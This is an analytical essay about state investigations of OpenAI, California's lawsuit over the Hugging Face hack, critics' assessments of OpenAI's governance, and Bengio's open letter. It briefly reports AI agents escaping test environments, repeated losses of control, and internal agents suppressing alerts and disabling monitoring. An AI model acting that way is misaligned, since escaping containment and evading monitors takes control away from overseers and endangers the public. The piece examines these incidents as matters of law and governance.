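Both attorneys general who had let the restructuring go ahead were investigating OpenAI within about a year. Bonta announced an inquiry in early September and said his office had been involved since the start of the Hugging Face incident, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had done the same. Jennings had said in 2025 that she was willing to sue, but a subpoena is not an accusation that the company broke the law.

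On 16 November, Bonta's office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco's Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. The second is that these tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

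Bonta's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blame a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. They write that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

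California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, it reflects badly on the settlement as well as on OpenAI. Bonta's office evidently did not learn what it needed to know from the regular meetings the MOU provides for, and a right to ask questions in a meeting is much less useful than a right to see internal records.

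### Why the lawsuit is not about the charity

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not charity law or the MOU. The Unfair Competition Law covers any business. A public nuisance is something that interferes with rights shared by a community or by many people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta could have brought both claims if OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the beginning.

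| Legal route | What the state would have to show | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law (used) | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Changes to those practices, civil penalties, repayment of improperly obtained money |
| Public nuisance (used) | Interference with rights that many people share | An order to end the danger |
| MOU | A breach of one of its written conditions | Enforcement of that condition |
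| Charity law | Directors' failure to serve the nonprofit's purpose | Possibly the removal of directors |

There are good practical reasons for Bonta's choice. To show that OpenAI made misleading statements, he can compare what it told the public with what it did. A charity case would require examining the directors' decisions and motives, and many of the MOU's safety terms are too general for a breach to be clear. He could also use general business law against OpenAI's competitors if their agents did the same thing.

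Charity law may still come into the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, and evidence that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety could later support a claim against its directors. For now, the choice of lawyers also suggests a consumer-protection approach. The complaint's first page does not list Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy who reminded OpenAI in 2024 that its assets were irrevocably dedicated to charity.

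The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so the total depends mostly on what counts as a violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million users, each would owe $2.5 billion. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable money, which Bonta is supposed to protect. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably benefit the public more than either penalty.

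OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI said in August that it was further isolating its test environments, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. Pusateri also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint contradicts this.

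The point about other laboratories has some support, since on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But a problem that all the laboratories share does not excuse a company that misdescribed its own precautions. The point is a better answer to the nuisance claim, because OpenAI can argue that it has already dealt with the danger and that a court should not impose rules on one developer alone. Against that, Bonta can point to OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, well after the company had begun strengthening its safeguards.

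### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* used court documents, press reports and OpenAI's own announcements to compare the company's conduct with what the critics thought charity law and the MOU required. The critics judged OpenAI more harshly on safety than on its board. They accused it of removing safety from its mission statement and dismantling its safety teams, including the Preparedness team, which it dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face incident. That team assessed severe risks from new models, so the timing looks bad even if its staff continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

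The card is useful because readers can check much of it, such as how many directors sit on both boards. But the critics had opposed the restructuring from the start and wrote that it "was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, so they were unlikely to give it a good grade.

Some of their accusations are also weaker than they look:

- In their summary they write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring. In the details they say this happened over roughly two years, and they count the superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, well before the settlement.
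- A new mission statement does not change the legal purpose stated in the nonprofit's articles.
- They treat proper staffing of the safety committee as an obligation under the MOU, but the agreement sets no staffing level against which anyone could measure OpenAI.

They also give OpenAI little credit for asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. They object, correctly, that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary, but asking for binding audits is at least a position that could cost the company money. OpenAI has reportedly supported regulation in public and resisted it in private, so it would be sensible to wait and see what it does when legislators propose specific rules.

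The card shows fairly convincingly that OpenAI met the settlement's requirements on board membership, but it shows little else. It does not show that nonprofit control caused any particular decision, good or bad. Establishing that would require comparing OpenAI with companies that have different structures.

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, made such a comparison for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, published on 19 November, Lévesque (2026) asked whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. She compared OpenAI with Google's parent, Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation, and with Anthropic, a PBC with a separate long-term benefit trust. OpenAI was especially useful to her because it had changed its structure,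 so she could also compare it with its own past.

All three companies claim to want to benefit humanity, but she found that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests. She attributed this to the cost of developing AI. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period. A company that constantly needs more capital has to keep investors happy, whatever its directors must value under its certificate of incorporation.

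This is close to what Bengio said about OpenAI in 2025. Lévesque's word "ultimately" also fits the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023.

Still, three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference. They compete in the same market, buy similar chips and recruit many of the same people, so they might behave alike even if a stronger structure would have changed how one of them behaved. OpenAI's current structure was also only about a year old when Lévesque published her report. Outsiders rarely learn when a board delays a product, so the companies may also differ in ways the public cannot see.

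Lévesque's finding is compatible with two possible lessons for the OpenAI dispute. One is that no corporate structure can withstand the need for capital, in which case the critics spent a lot of effort defending something that could not have worked for long. The other is that the existing structures are just too weak, and attorneys general should have demanded stronger terms. The events of July slightly favour the second, since the safety committee lacked ordinary things that money could buy, such as a permanent staff.

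### Bengio's call to leave frontier companies

Hinton's best-known comments on OpenAI's structure date from 2024 and 2025, when he wanted the attorneys general to hold the company to its mission. Bonta has since taken OpenAI to court, but over its testing and public statements rather than the mission Hinton was defending.

On 8 October 2026, the news site Transformer published an open letter from Bengio, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), to researchers who had trained under him or learned from his work. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. The letter was aimed at all the leading AI companies and was not a comment on OpenAI's restructuring.

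Part of Bengio's argument does concern company structure, though. He wrote that the chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race they believe they are in. The week before, he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the recent AI incidents, and Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given speeches very similar to his. Bengio did not think their companies' actions matched those speeches. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

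Bengio had expressed distrust of OpenAI in June 2025. He now distrusted every frontier company, and concluded that employees should consider withdrawing their labour. He also didn't expect governments to regulate sufficiently in time. The campaign Hinton had joined, by contrast, depended on two government officials.

Employees have power over OpenAI, as their threat to leave in November 2023 showed. If a large share of its researchers left over safety, the company would find it hard to ignore them. But Bengio was speaking mainly to those who put safety first, and if only they leave, the people who remain may be less inclined to object to a dangerous test. The public would also lose potential whistleblowers. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stay.

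Christiano had made nearly the opposite choice a month earlier by joining the Foundation's board. Unlike a researcher at a separate nonprofit, he can ask for information as a director and vote on who runs the company, but he can also be outvoted nine to two on every decision.

For those who do leave, Bengio offered his nonprofit, LawZero, as an example of an organisation that answers to no shareholders. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work that month, over six times what it had when it started, and that it had a plan to secure billions more. The funding partly resolves the doubt about whether donations could pay for research on the most capable systems, though $200 million is a hundredth of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. But it also creates a new difficulty, because LawZero said at its launch that it wanted to be free from government and market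 pressure, and two governments are now among its largest backers.
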